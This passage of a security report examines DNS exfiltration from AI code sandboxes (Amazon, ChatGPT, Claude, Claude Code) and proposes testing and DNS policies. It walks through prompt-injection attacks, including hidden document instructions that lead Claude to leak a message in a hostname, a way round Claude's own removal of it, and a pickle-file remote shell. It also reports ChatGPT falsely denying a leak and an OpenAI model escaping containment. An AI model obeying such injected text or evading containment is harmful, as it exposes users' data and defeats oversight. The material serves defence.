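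Gebala tested whether the gap affects the code interpreter by running it in a VPC with no route to the internet. The interpreter could not connect to google.com but could still look up the site's address. Gebala then added a DNS firewall that allowed names under amazonaws.com and refused everything else. The same code in the same VPC could no longer look up google.com but could still look up Amazon's own services.

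Gebala did not set up a name server to receive data, and the resolver could have had google.com's address in its cache. The test therefore doesn't directly demonstrate a leak. But a name containing a stolen key would not be in the cache, so the resolver would have to forward the query.

The default had not changed by December 2026. In *DNS Exfiltration From an Air-Gapped VPC*, Mikhalev (2026) ran a similar test on ordinary cloud machines, without AgentCore. Public names resolved in a VPC with no internet connection until a DNS firewall blocked them.

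The claim that VPC mode still resolves public names unless the customer adds a DNS firewall is therefore correct. Since April 2026, a customer who follows the advice to leave sandbox mode and moves to VPC mode without adding the firewall reopens a channel that AWS has closed in sandbox mode.

| Setup (late April 2026) | Direct connections | Looks up public names? |
|---|---|---|
| Public mode | The whole internet | Yes |
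| Sandbox mode | S3, including other people's buckets | No |
| VPC mode, no internet route | Only what the customer connects | Yes |
| The same, with a DNS firewall | Only what the customer connects | No, apart from permitted names |

AWS told Unit 42 about DNS Firewall, and its public statement pointed to guidance on DNS. But in June 2026, its setup guide for VPC mode did not mention DNS Firewall. It advised customers with failing lookups to make sure that DNS resolution was switched on. Another AWS guide, copied in HKU SPACE's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026), explains how to restrict an agent's domains with AWS Network Firewall. Network Firewall is useful for web traffic, but it is one of the three controls that don't block queries to the resolver.

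Companies also need to know which interpreters they have. Gebala wrote a short program to list them by network mode and found that it missed the built-in interpreter AWS provides in every account, because AWS's listing command returns only interpreters that customers create. A team that uses the built-in one could get a clean report even though the program never checked that interpreter.

A VPC with a DNS firewall may still need access to S3. Sood recommends routing that traffic through a gateway endpoint, a private connection to S3 that can block every bucket except those the customer lists. The interpreter can then use the company's own storage but cannot upload to a stranger's, an option that sandbox mode does not offer.

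## DNS in the ChatGPT and Claude sandboxes, 2025–2026

Researchers found the same gap in the ChatGPT and Claude sandboxes as in Amazon's code interpreter. The sandboxes blocked ordinary web traffic to unapproved sites but still looked up public domain names. Amazon's customers are developers who choose a network mode, but most ChatGPT and Claude users never configure a sandbox and may not know they are using one. Attackers who target these users usually want their conversations, which may include a medical report or a draft contract.

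### How a conversation reaches the sandbox

The language model receives the text of the conversation, but the code it writes runs in a separate container and can't read that text. To leak the text through the container's DNS, an attacker first has to get it into the container.

Documents that users attach are often already in the sandbox. ChatGPT stores uploaded files in the container so that code can analyse them. According to Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*, Claude's sandbox can also open the files in a user's projects, which are collections of reference material for related chats.

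The model can bring the rest into the sandbox, because it can read the conversation and write files. Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude's Sandbox* describes an attack in which the researcher asked Claude to copy a chat message into a text file. Claude saved the file in the sandbox folder where it puts documents for users. Anthropic could hardly forbid this step, since Claude does much the same when a user asks it to write up a discussion as a Word document.

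Claude may also be able to reach older conversations. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger hid instructions in a document that a user asked Claude to summarise. Claude used its chat search feature to find the latest conversation and saved it in the sandbox. It then uploaded the file to Anthropic's servers with the attacker's account key, as in the theft from Claude Cowork. Each uploaded file could be up to 30 megabytes.

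Rehberger reported this attack on October 25, 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later, classing it as a model safety issue outside the scope of its security vulnerability programme. On October 30, Anthropic called that decision a mistake and confirmed that researchers could report such leaks as vulnerabilities. Zenity reported the DNS leak four weeks later.

### A pasted prompt in ChatGPT

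OpenAI had put several controls on sending chat data out of ChatGPT. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes three of them:

- The web search tool does not allow sensitive chat content to go out in specially written search addresses.
- A custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up with their own instructions and files, can send data to outside services through a feature called Actions. The user first gets a dialog with the destination and the data, and can refuse.
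- The sandbox for running code blocks direct connections to the internet.

Check Point's researchers tried to connect to outside hosts from the sandbox and failed, as OpenAI intended. But the sandbox could still look up domain names, and its resolver forwarded the queries to public name servers. These lookups did not use the search tool or an Action, so they did not trigger the controls on either, and they needed no direct connection to the attacker's server. The researchers could therefore use DNS tunnelling to send pieces of a conversation to their own server.

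The attack began when a user pasted a malicious prompt into a chat. From then on, ChatGPT could send out a summary of each new message while replying normally. Depending on the prompt, the leaked data could be the user's own words, text from uploaded files or the model's conclusions.

People often copy prompts from websites and social media, so an attacker could present this one as a productivity aid. Check Point suggests that an offer to unlock paid features for free would work even better. Someone who expects such a trick is less likely to worry about long, unreadable text in the prompt.

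As in Anthropic's phishing exercise, the user supplied the instructions, so the model had little reason to distrust them. Check Point showed that the leak was possible in ChatGPT but did not report how often it worked.

An attacker can also write the malicious instructions into a custom GPT, so that the people who use it don't have to paste anything. OpenAI does not give GPT builders access to other people's conversations with their GPTs, but a dishonest builder could have used DNS to collect parts of those conversations.

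### The medical demonstration

Check Point built a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. In the demonstration, a user uploaded a PDF of laboratory results that included the patient's name, described some symptoms and asked for help with the results. The GPT gave the user a medical assessment, while the researchers' server received the patient's identity and the assessment.

The user then asked whether the uploaded data had been sent anywhere. ChatGPT said that it had not and that the file was only in a secure internal location. No approval dialog had appeared, so the user had no obvious reason to doubt the answer.

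The chosen data suits DNS because the model had already reduced the medical records to the part most worth stealing, which might fit in a few queries. The full set might be too large to send conveniently in domain names.

The researchers also used DNS answers to send commands into the container, which gave them a remote shell. The model did not check these commands, and the output went to the researchers without appearing in the chat. Check Point does not report reaching other users' data this way, so the demonstrated damage was limited to one conversation's container.

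When Check Point reported the flaw, OpenAI replied that it had already identified the underlying problem itself. OpenAI finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026, more than five weeks before Check Point published. Check Point does not say when it reported the flaw or when OpenAI found the problem, so it is unclear how long OpenAI knew about the channel before closing it.

The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence of malicious use, and Check Point found no indication of it. However, any victims would have received normal answers, and Check Point does not mention searching old DNS logs, where traces of an attack would most likely appear.

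### Claude's refused web requests

Zenity's researcher tested Claude's sandbox with its default settings, which let code contact a short list of approved domains. The egress proxy blocked web requests to other domains, but only after the DNS lookup had taken place.

To turn this into an attack, the researcher wrote a document that looked like a company policy on using Claude and saved it in Google Drive, which was connected to Claude. The attack then ran as follows:

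1. The user asked Claude to summarise the document.
2. A section headed "Security Measures" told Claude to carry out a mandatory test of whether its sandbox blocked outside traffic.
3. Claude saved an earlier message from the chat in a file. It then requested a web page from an address whose hostname included the text of that file.
4. The lookup delivered the text to a server the researcher was monitoring. The proxy refused the web request with a 403 error, which means "Forbidden".

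At first, Claude kept removing the message from the hostname before making the request. Zenity describes this as unhelpful tidying, though it may have been partly caution. The researcher got round it by having the shell insert the file's contents into the hostname as the command ran, so Claude never had to write the message there. The same shell feature had let hidden commands past Cursor's approval list.

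The test used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and required one harmless message. Zenity gives no success rate, and later Claude models have resisted hidden instructions better in Anthropic's tests. But the network flaw did not depend on the model, because any program running in the sandbox could have made the same lookup.

### Closed in December, open again by May

Zenity reported the leak to Anthropic on November 28, 2025. Anthropic confirmed it on December 4 and paid a reward four days later. On December 12 the researcher repeated the test and found the channel closed.

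Some months later, while writing up the work, the researcher repeated the old test and found that the DNS lookups were getting out again. Anthropic said a newer deployment had brought the problem back. Zenity does not say exactly when the problem returned, but it was in the 24 weeks between the successful retest and Zenity's second report on May 29, 2026.

The researcher used the second opening to build a remote shell. Zenity wrote that its researcher had never seen anyone achieve DNS tunnelling with an AI system, although BeyondTrust and Check Point had both published examples in March.

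This time the attack started with a pickle file, which Python uses to save objects. A pickle file can contain code that runs as soon as Python loads it, so loading one from an untrusted source is unsafe. When the researcher uploaded such a file, Claude wrote and ran a short script to load it without first checking its contents.

The code in the file then queried the researcher's name server for a command every few seconds. The server sent commands in TXT records, and the code returned the output as a series of lookups encoded in base32. Amazon's sandbox had allowed only address records, which hold much less, so an attacker could send commands to Claude's sandbox faster. The researcher listed files and printed the sandbox's environment variables.

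The shell also made its lookups directly, without requesting a web page, so the proxy never received a request to check.

Anthropic closed the second report as a duplicate on the day it arrived, because another researcher had already reported the reopened channel and Anthropic was tracking it. Anthropic therefore already knew about the channel on May 29 but had not yet blocked it. It reasoned that one fix would deal with both the leak and the shell, since blocking the outgoing query would also block the answer carrying a command. That is correct, because DNS servers only reply to queries.

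It is unclear whether Anthropic has closed the channel again. Zenity does not report a second fix, and Anthropic's help page on the sandbox does not mention DNS.

### What the models assumed about the sandbox

According to Check Point Research, ChatGPT allowed the leak because it assumed that code in its sandbox could not send data out, so it did not treat a lookup containing a patient's name as a transfer that it should resist or that needed the user's consent. The researchers don't report testing this explanation, for example by telling the model that DNS was open and trying again. The explanation is plausible, though, because the assumption was true of ordinary connections, and trying to fetch a web page would produce an error that seemed to confirm it.

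The hidden instructions in Zenity's document exploited a similar assumption by asking Claude to check that the sandbox blocked outside traffic. A test request is harmless if the block works, so the instruction looks reasonable to a model that accounts for the proxy but not the DNS lookup before it. The 403 error then made the test appear to have passed.

A model can learn that a DNS lookup sends out the queried name, and that knowledge might have prevented some of these leaks. But the model would also need accurate information about its own sandbox. If Anthropic had told Claude in December 2025 that outside lookups were blocked, that would have been true until a later deployment made it false.

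The same limitation makes ChatGPT's denial worthless as evidence. The model had access only to the conversation and its code's output, and neither recorded what the resolver had forwarded. Someone would have needed the DNS logs to find out whether data had left.

A more suspicious model would also have had little influence once the remote shells were running, because in both products the attacker's commands went directly to a program in the container. Claude might have avoided the pickle attack by inspecting the file without loading it. Anthropic argues that protections in the model will never be completely effective and can't be the only defence.

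### The two cases compared

The attacks differ in whom the attacker has to deceive and in what the user might notice:

| Attack | Who must be deceived | What the researchers took | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, pasted prompt | The user, into pasting it | Summaries of later messages | Normal replies, no warning |
| ChatGPT, custom GPT | The user, into trusting the GPT | A patient's identity and medical assessment | Normal replies and, if asked, a denial |
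| Claude, Google Drive document | The model, by hidden instructions | An earlier message | Claude's actions, including a refused request |
| Claude, pickle file | The user, into giving Claude the file | Output of commands run in the sandbox | No reply while the shell is running |

Both ChatGPT attacks also required the model to carry out the attacker's instructions, but by then the user had made a risky choice. Advice not to paste strangers' prompts could prevent some of those attacks. It would help less in the Google Drive attack, where the user only asked for a summary of what looked like a company policy. An attacker might get such a document into a folder shared by colleagues, who would have little reason to suspect it.

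A Claude user had a better chance of noticing something wrong. Anthropic designed Claude to summarise its actions as it works, and advises users to stop Claude if it uses data unexpectedly. Someone who read the steps might have wondered why a summary required a web request. But the request failed, and a user who saw this could easily have concluded that the sandbox had prevented a leak.

The pickle attack was more disruptive because Claude could not answer until the attacker ended the session or the code reached its time limit. Most people would probably take this for a slow or broken reply, especially after uploading an unfamiliar type of file.

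The data an attacker can take depends partly on timing. The prompt pasted into ChatGPT affected later messages, while the Google Drive document led Claude to send out a message from before Claude had read it. In Zenity's test, starting a new chat before opening a stranger's file would have kept the earlier message out of reach. This might not have been enough in Rehberger's test, where Claude searched past chats.

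Anthropic acknowledges that hidden instructions could make Claude leak prompts, project files and data from connected services such as Google's. Zenity extracted only a chat message, but the same method should work for any text that Claude can read and save in the sandbox. A 30-megabyte file, the largest upload Claude accepts, would take nearly six hours to send through DNS at ten queries a second. Anthropic limits how long a sandbox can run, which might cut off such a transfer but would not prevent a leak of a few sentences.

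In May 2026 Anthropic described the possible damage from code running in Claude's chat sandbox as minimal. That is a fair description of the risk to the user's computer, which the code can't reach. The risk to the conversation is larger, and it grows when the user connects an email account or a shared drive.

The ChatGPT and Claude findings do not show whether Google's and Microsoft's code interpreters could leak data in the same way. Google's Gemini has also had a Python sandbox, and Lupin & Holmes' *We hacked Google’s A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* (2025) reports getting part of Gemini's source code, which is a different problem from a DNS channel that exposes users' conversations. Finding out whether either company's sandbox has such a channel would require testing outside DNS lookups in each one.

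### Testing DNS after every deployment

Zenity's retest confirmed that Anthropic's first fix worked, but it covered only the version Anthropic was running that day. Vendors keep changing the software and network settings around a sandbox. DNS may also have to keep working for approved package servers, so an unrelated change can let the sandbox look up other names again. Amazon had deliberately reopened its own DNS channel when it withdrew its first fix.

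Neither of Zenity's attacks on Claude's chat sandbox broke through gVisor, the established tool it uses to isolate containers. Before launch, Anthropic had focused its security review on the newer parts it had built around gVisor, including the network configuration. The problem did arise in those parts, but it came from a mistake in a later deployment, which the review could not have caught.

An ordinary test of the egress filter, which requests a forbidden web page and checks that the proxy refuses it, could also miss the mistake. Claude's sandbox would have passed this test in November 2025, even though the request leaked the message before the proxy refused it.

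A better test checks whether the query reaches its destination. After each deployment, a program in the new sandbox looks up a random name under a domain whose authoritative name server the vendor controls. If the name appears in that server's log, the vendor stops the deployment. The name must be new each time, because a cached answer could keep the query from reaching the server and cause the test to miss an open channel.

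The vendor also needs to confirm that the log works by running the same test on an unrestricted machine. If that test produces no entry, an empty log from the sandbox is not evidence that the sandbox blocked the lookup.

Zenity's first attack began with a web request and its second looked up names directly, so the test should also try both. It should request TXT records as well as addresses, in case a rule covers only one type. None of this requires a language model or a successful prompt injection, so the vendor can run the test automatically and repeat it between deployments. If the test fails, the vendor can correct the resolver's rules before any users' conversations are at risk.

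The test should cover every network setting that customers can choose, including "off". Anthropic tells organisations that turning off network access "eliminates this risk entirely", apart from connections through MCP. That is true only if the setting blocks outside DNS lookups as well as web requests. Zenity tested the default configuration and does not report a test with network access turned off, so its findings don't show whether Anthropic's claim is correct.

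Organisations should also check which setting they have, because Anthropic's help page describes network access on Team plans as off by default in one place and as on by default for package managers in another. An administrator who wants to rely on the "off" setting can select it and then test it by asking Claude to make the same lookup.

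## Flaws in sandbox network proxies, 2025–2026

In the leak from Claude's chat sandbox, the container looked up a name before the proxy refused the request. From late 2025, vendors of coding agents that run on a developer's machine adopted a design that reverses this order. The operating system blocks every direct connection from the sandbox, including connections to a DNS resolver. Outbound traffic must go through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each name against a domain allowlist before looking it up.

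Anthropic added this design to Claude Code in October 2025 to reduce approval fatigue and reports that it cut permission prompts by 84%. Codex has had a similar local proxy since version 0.129, according to *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026). Docker sends all TCP traffic from its sandboxes through a proxy on the user's machine and blocks other protocols by default. Vercel (2026) runs its sandboxes in the cloud and filters their traffic, including DNS, from outside the virtual machine, so code inside can't change the filter.

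### How the proxy closes the DNS route

On Linux, Claude Code runs sandboxed commands in a separate network namespace (a private set of network connections) with no route to outside networks. On macOS, Apple's Seatbelt framework normally blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. Claude Code also sets environment variables that tell programs where to find the proxy.

The variables alone would restrict only programs that follow them, because malware can ignore them. The operating system's block prevents programs that ignore the variables from connecting to anything outside.

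Suppose a hijacked agent uses curl to request a web page and puts a stolen key in the hostname, as in the attack on Claude's chat sandbox. In Claude Code's sandbox, the request runs as follows:

1. curl passes the hostname to the proxy without looking it up.
2. The proxy compares the hostname with the lists of allowed and denied domains.
3. If the name is on neither list, the proxy refuses the connection or waits for the user or the classifier to decide, depending on the settings. No DNS query has left the machine.
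4. If the name is allowed, the proxy looks it up and makes the connection.

A ping fails sooner because it doesn't use the proxy and so can't look up the name. The sandbox also blocks its test packets. Anthropic's troubleshooting guide lists name-resolution errors as a normal symptom when a tool tries to connect without the proxy. A program that uses a proxy doesn't need a resolver, unlike code in Amazon's sandbox, which needed one to find S3.

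The proxy still looks up the names it allows, so an allowlist entry that covers every name under a domain lets an agent send data through DNS to whoever runs that domain's name server. When a user approves a request for an unfamiliar hostname, the proxy looks up that name too, which sends out any secret in it.

Plain ssh and most database drivers ignore the proxy variables, so they can't connect even to an allowed host. Users can exclude such commands from the sandbox, but the commands then run with the user's full access and no network filter. Anthropic suggests excluding gh on macOS when it can't verify certificates inside the sandbox. This could be risky, because the Nx malware used gh to publish stolen files.

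Claude can also retry a failed command outside the sandbox. The user or the classifier normally has to approve the retry, but a rule that allows curl also covers retries of curl commands. Someone who wrote that rule to avoid approval prompts may not realise that it can also remove the network filter. Users can turn off these retries with a setting.

### An empty list that allowed everything

The first published flaw, CVE-2025-66479, was in sandbox-runtime, the open-source library on which Anthropic built Claude Code's sandbox. If a user set an empty list of allowed domains to block all network access, the library left the network open.

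With an empty list of allowed domains, the code should have restricted the network without starting a proxy, since there was no traffic to let through. Instead, it did both only if the list had entries, so an empty list left the network unrestricted. The flaw affected only people who had asked for the strictest setting, because a list with one domain worked correctly.

According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, the sandbox became generally available on October 20, 2025, and Anthropic fixed this flaw in Claude Code on November 26. The advisory, in CIRCL's *GHSA-9gqj-5w7c-vx47* (2025), followed on December 4 and credits the GitHub user bendrucker. Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, also reported the flaw.

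INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 1.8 out of 10. The ping flaw in Claude Code had scored 7.1, although a DNS lookup carries far less data than the open connections this flaw allows. The score may be low because an attack requires a particular setting and hostile code already running in the sandbox, but users choose that setting to keep such code from sending anything out.

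The CVE lists only the library, sandbox-runtime. Lyons (2026) reports in *Even Claude agrees* that Guan asked for a separate CVE for Claude Code and that Anthropic refused because the root cause was in the library. That reason is accurate, but the listing doesn't help developers who have never heard of sandbox-runtime.

### One hostname read in two ways

The second flaw affected users whose allowlist contained a wildcard, such as `*.google.com`. It was in the proxy's code for SOCKS5, a protocol for relaying many kinds of network connection.

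The filter applied wildcard rules by checking the end of the requested hostname. Guan found that a null byte inside the hostname could defeat this check. A null byte is a character with the value zero, which much low-level software treats as the end of the text. The filter read the whole hostname and found a permitted ending, but the operating system stopped at the null byte and connected to the host named before it.

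RyotaK had found similar errors in Claude Code's approval rules, which checked commands against a pattern before the shell changed their meaning. In both cases, the software checked something different from what the computer eventually did.

An attacker still had to get code running in the sandbox, through hidden instructions or a malicious package. That code could then send whole files, including any cloud credentials it could read, to any server over an ordinary connection. Guan advised anyone who had used a wildcard on a machine with credentials to treat theft as possible at any time during the whole period.

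OECD's *Claude Code AI Sandbox Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Developer Data* (2026) is an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents. It mentions no confirmed exploitation, but any victims had little reason to look for connections that the sandbox was supposed to block.

### The repair and the missing advisory

The hostname flaw lasted more than five months:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 20, 2025 | The sandbox becomes generally available with the flaw |
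| March 27, 2026 | Anthropic publishes a fix in the library's public repository |
| March 31 | Claude Code 2.1.88 includes the fix, according to Anthropic |
| April 3 | Guan reports the flaw; Anthropic later closes the report as a duplicate |
| May 20 | Guan publishes the findings |

Guan gives 2.1.90 as the first fixed version. Anthropic's *Week 14 · March 30* (2026) places versions 2.1.86 to 2.1.91 in the week ending April 3, so the two accounts differ by a few days at most, and both have the fix in version 2.1.90.

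Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its security team had found and fixed the flaw before receiving Guan's report. Guan told Lyons that he did not dispute this timeline. He complained that Anthropic had issued no CVE or advisory and had not mentioned the flaw in its release notes. The headline list in Anthropic's weekly summary includes new features such as flicker-free rendering, but no security fix. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out that anyone could view the change in the public repository.

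Anthropic's reply establishes who found the flaw first, but users needed to know whether their data had been at risk. Users who got the fix through an automatic update would not learn from it that they should replace keys that might have leaked since October. The code change was also public four days before the fixed version of Claude Code was released, and such changes are more useful to people looking for flaws than to ordinary users.

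Guan thinks it is reasonable for a vendor not to issue a CVE if it publishes an advisory. He also argues that a sandbox with a hole is worse than none, because its users think they are protected. That is slightly overstated, since the flawed proxy still blocked ordinary connections to unlisted sites. But people who trust a sandbox often let commands run in it without approval, so they may have no other check when it fails.

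Anthropic's descriptions of the sandbox encouraged that trust. In October 2025, the company wrote that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated" by the sandbox. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Sandboxing* still told users that a hijacked Claude could not send data to an attacker's server, although it listed exceptions further down. By October 2026, Anthropic was telling users that the sandbox reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary.

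Vercel, like Anthropic, has had trouble with network filtering. In October, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the security company AIR had found a filtering flaw in Vercel's sandbox that could let data out. Vercel told AIR that it needed time to find a patch.

### Design rules for a proxy

A proxy should refuse connections by default. The sandbox should have no network access if the allowlist is empty or missing, or if the proxy has crashed. Docker's *Policies* describes a "Locked Down" preset that blocks even the language model provider's servers until the user allows them. The less strict "Balanced" preset also denies by default but initially allows a list of package managers, code hosts and common cloud services.

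Claude Code's allowlist starts empty, and the proxy normally prompts the user about a new host or blocks it. But in `bypassPermissions` mode, it allows unlisted hosts unless the user has turned on `strictAllowlist` or an administrator has locked the list. Without either safeguard, a hijacked agent in this mode can send data to any server or leak it in a hostname that the proxy looks up. Claude Code also runs commands without a sandbox if a required component is missing, unless the user has set `failIfUnavailable`. A company that relies on the sandbox should change both defaults.

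The proxy should also parse each hostname only once. It should reject names containing invalid characters, convert the others to a standard form, and use that form for both the check and the connection. This would have prevented the null-byte flaw, and it protects against other characters that two programs might interpret differently.

Entries in an allowlist or denylist can be ambiguous. In IPv6, `::1:443` could be a complete address or the address `::1` followed by a port number. Claude Code blocks both readings if the entry is in a denylist. If it is in an allowlist, Claude Code never allows more than the user wrote and may drop the entry. The user may then have to fix a blocked connection, which is better than unknowingly allowing the wrong one.

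An allowed domain name can lead to an unexpected address, because whoever controls the domain chooses the answer to the DNS query. Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to. That address could belong to a private service on the developer's own machine or, on a cloud server, to the metadata service that hands out credentials. The proxy now refuses names that resolve only to such local addresses. A proxy should also connect to the exact address it checked, because a second lookup might return a different one.

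Encryption can prevent a proxy from seeing which site a program requests. In domain fronting, a program gives the proxy the name of an allowed site but requests a different site inside the encrypted connection. This can work when the same hosting service handles both sites. Claude Code's proxy does not normally decrypt traffic, so it can't compare the two names, and Anthropic warns about this.

Users can replace Claude Code's sandbox proxy with their own proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic. Claude Code's domain lists and local-address check don't apply to traffic sent through the replacement, so the replacement has to provide both.

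Testing should start with the empty configuration. A typical test allows one domain, requests another and expects a refusal, and Claude Code would have passed it with either published flaw present. These tests cover the cases it misses:

| Test | Correct result | Problem it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Request any public site with an empty allowlist | No connection | CVE-2025-66479 |
| Request a malformed hostname with a wildcard on the allowlist | Refusal before any DNS lookup | The null-byte flaw |
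| Request an allowed name that leads to a local address | Refusal | The gap before version 2.1.284 |
| Request an allowed site with the proxy stopped | No connection | A sandbox that opens when its proxy fails |
| Look up a new name without using the proxy | No query at the test domain's name server | A DNS leak |

The vendor needs to run these tests on both Linux and macOS, because the two operating systems block connections differently. Users checking their own setup should ask Claude to run the commands, because commands they type at Claude Code's shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox. If Claude offers to retry a blocked command without the sandbox, they should decline, because the retry would test only their ordinary internet connection.

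## Closing the DNS channel

In September 2026, an OpenAI research model reached the internet through a gap in DNS filtering, and OpenAI paused work on its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Training resumed on October 1 with stronger controls.

Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) report in *Model-as-a-Trojan* that OpenAI combined a DNS allowlist with blocks at two independent layers, so a gap in one layer should no longer be enough to let data out.

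Models in training also search and browse an offline copy of the web. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of OpenAI's most advanced models now uses this copy. The model in the September incident was already supposed to be using such a copy, so the copy alone was not enough. It does make a strict DNS policy more practical, because a model that reads web pages from local storage has little need to look up public names.

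The other defence is continual testing. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using the company's strongest models to attack its own containment. The models found weaknesses, and OpenAI sent fixes to several open-source projects, including gVisor, which isolates Claude's chat sandbox, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. Continued testing is now a condition for approving new training runs. Some outside connections remain because OpenAI needs them to run and monitor experiments.

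These changes cover OpenAI's research systems. A company that uses Codex or ChatGPT can't infer from them how those products handle DNS.

### Five ways to handle lookups

Anyone who runs a sandbox can choose among five broad ways to handle DNS, listed here from strictest to loosest:

| Control | What it stops | What it breaks | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resolver | All ordinary lookups | Programs that connect to other machines by name | Data sent over any connection that remains, such as a git proxy |
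| Lookups only by the egress proxy | Lookups of unapproved names | Programs that ignore proxy settings | Made-up names under an approved wildcard; data sent to approved hosts |
| A resolver that answers only for approved names | Lookups of unapproved names | Builds that need a name nobody listed | The same as with a proxy |
| A DNS firewall with a blocklist | Lookups of domains known to be harmful | Little, unless the list contains a mistake | Lookups of any other domain |
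| Logging alone | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |

Removing the resolver suits jobs such as running tests after setup has installed everything they need. The agent can keep working because the language model doesn't have to share a network with the agent's commands. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out*, a guide for people who run models on their own computers, recommends cutting the agent's tools off from the network and reaching the model through a local socket, a connection between programs on the same machine. If the sandbox also needs one internal server, the operator can write that server's name and address in a file on the machine, but this works badly for cloud services, whose addresses change.

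An egress proxy applies the same list to lookups and connections, so a host can't be allowed for one and blocked for the other. However, all outbound access then depends on the proxy. In April 2026, a user of a hosted sandbox posted test results showing that the proxy had stopped accepting connections. Requests that skipped the proxy also failed, because the sandbox couldn't look up any of the six public hosts the user tried. A proxy should fail this way, even though the outage left the user unable to work.

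A resolver with an allowlist is more convenient for database drivers and other programs that can't use a proxy. In an October 2026 experiment at the software company JFrog, Haryati and Zychlinski found that such a resolver stopped a leak that had succeeded on a network that allowed only DNS traffic.

The resolver has to refuse a name before it forwards the query. If a filter completes the lookup and then replaces the answer, the program gets an error, but the attacker's name server already has the data. The sandbox must also be unable to reach any other resolver, including public ones that accept encrypted queries over HTTPS. Blocking the usual DNS port does not stop those queries, since they look like web traffic.

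Some operators also limit the types of DNS record a sandbox can request. BeyondTrust's remote session got around such a limit in Amazon's sandbox, so limiting record types is useful alongside a list of approved names but a poor substitute for it.

"DNS firewall" can mean either an allowlist or a blocklist. Gebala and Mikhalev both set up Amazon's product to refuse everything except approved names. A blocklist refuses only the names on it, so somebody has to identify a domain as harmful before the firewall can stop it, and an attacker can register a new domain in minutes. Blocklists make more sense in an office, where nobody could list every site the staff will need, than in a container that builds one project.

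Logging can help a company investigate a leak, but Haryati and Zychlinski distinguish recording from detecting, because a log doesn't alert anyone if nobody checks it. An alert may not be enough either. In September, OpenAI's monitoring raised one within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Even a working shutdown would have come too late to keep an API key from leaking.

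A log of DNS lookups is more useful when the resolver also refuses names. The refused names show that something tried to send data out, and the company still has time to find the cause. But if a refused name contains a key, the log contains it too, so the company should replace the key and restrict who can read the log.

### A DNS policy for one build

Suppose a build installs JavaScript packages from npm and downloads test data from a company's own storage bucket on Amazon S3. It needs two names, registry.npmjs.org and, say, acme-tests.s3.eu-west-1.amazonaws.com. Its DNS policy could read as follows:

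1. The sandbox may send DNS queries only to the company's resolver. The firewall blocks all other resolvers, including those that accept encrypted queries.
2. The resolver answers address queries for exactly these two names.
3. It refuses every other name, including other names under npmjs.org and amazonaws.com, without passing the query on.
4. It refuses every other type of record, even for the two approved names.
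5. If an approved name is an alias for another name, the resolver follows the alias itself. The sandbox still can't look up the other name directly.
6. The resolver logs each refusal and alerts whoever is responsible for the build.
7. Only a person can change the policy, from outside the sandbox.

Code in this sandbox can look up only two names, each with two types of address record (one for each version of the internet protocol), so it can send only four different queries. Each lookup can therefore convey at most two bits (log₂ 4) through the choice of query, and a 40-byte (320-bit) key would take 160 lookups instead of one. The timing of the lookups could convey a little more. The channel is still closed for practical purposes, because an attacker would have to watch the queries arrive at name servers used by npm or Amazon, and the resolver would answer most of them from its cache.

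Finding which names to approve takes some work. Python's pip normally needs two hosts for public packages, pypi.org for the index and files.pythonhosted.org for the files. Mikhalev had to provide access to S3 as well as Amazon's container registry, because the registry stores the contents of its images in S3. A team can find these names by running the build once with an unrestricted resolver and reading the log. The trial should use no real secrets, and the team should review every name before approving it, since a malicious package might contact its own domain during the run.

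The policy controls only lookups, so a hijacked agent could still publish the company's files on npm. If the company uses a read-only mirror to prevent that, the policy should list the mirror instead of npm.

The storage rule has a similar gap because many S3 buckets share the same network addresses. Code that has looked up the company's bucket could use the returned address to reach someone else's. Mikhalev sent storage traffic through a gateway endpoint, which Sood also recommends because it can block access to other people's buckets.

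### Approving a whole shared domain

Replacing a list of exact names with a wildcard, as someone might when a cloud service uses dozens of hosts, lets code make up labels again. The danger then depends on who runs the name servers under that domain.

Imagine a hosting company that owns host.example and gives each customer a name such as customer7.host.example. The company also lets customers run their own name servers for names below that. A sandbox whose resolver approves everything under host.example could then leak data in four steps:

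1. Code in the sandbox looks up blue.customer7.host.example, where "blue" again stands for the stolen data.
2. The resolver approves the query because the name ends in host.example.
3. The hosting company's name server refers the resolver to customer 7's server, just as the .com servers refer it to the servers for example.com.
4. The resolver sends the full name to customer 7's server, where "blue" appears in the log.

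The resolver has followed its rule correctly, and the attacker only had to become a customer. The outcome would be different with a narrower rule or a different hosting company:

| Approved entry | Can code make up a label? | Who could receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| files.host.example only | No | Nobody |
| Everything under host.example, where the company runs all the name servers | Yes | The hosting company |
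| Everything under host.example, where customers can run name servers | Yes | The hosting company or any customer |

Amazon's domain seems to belong in the second row. Gebala's firewall allowed every name under amazonaws.com, and lookups of those names normally end at Amazon's servers. That makes the wildcard much safer than one for host.example, but the customer is relying on Amazon's DNS setup, which the customer can't easily check.

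The wildcard is riskier if the egress filter also uses it. Code can then connect directly to anything a stranger has rented under the domain, regardless of who runs the name servers, as in Rehberger's attack through azure.com.

A wildcard also has to match whole labels. A rule that checks only whether a name ends in "npmjs.org" would approve notnpmjs.org, which anyone could have registered.

### Leaving less to steal

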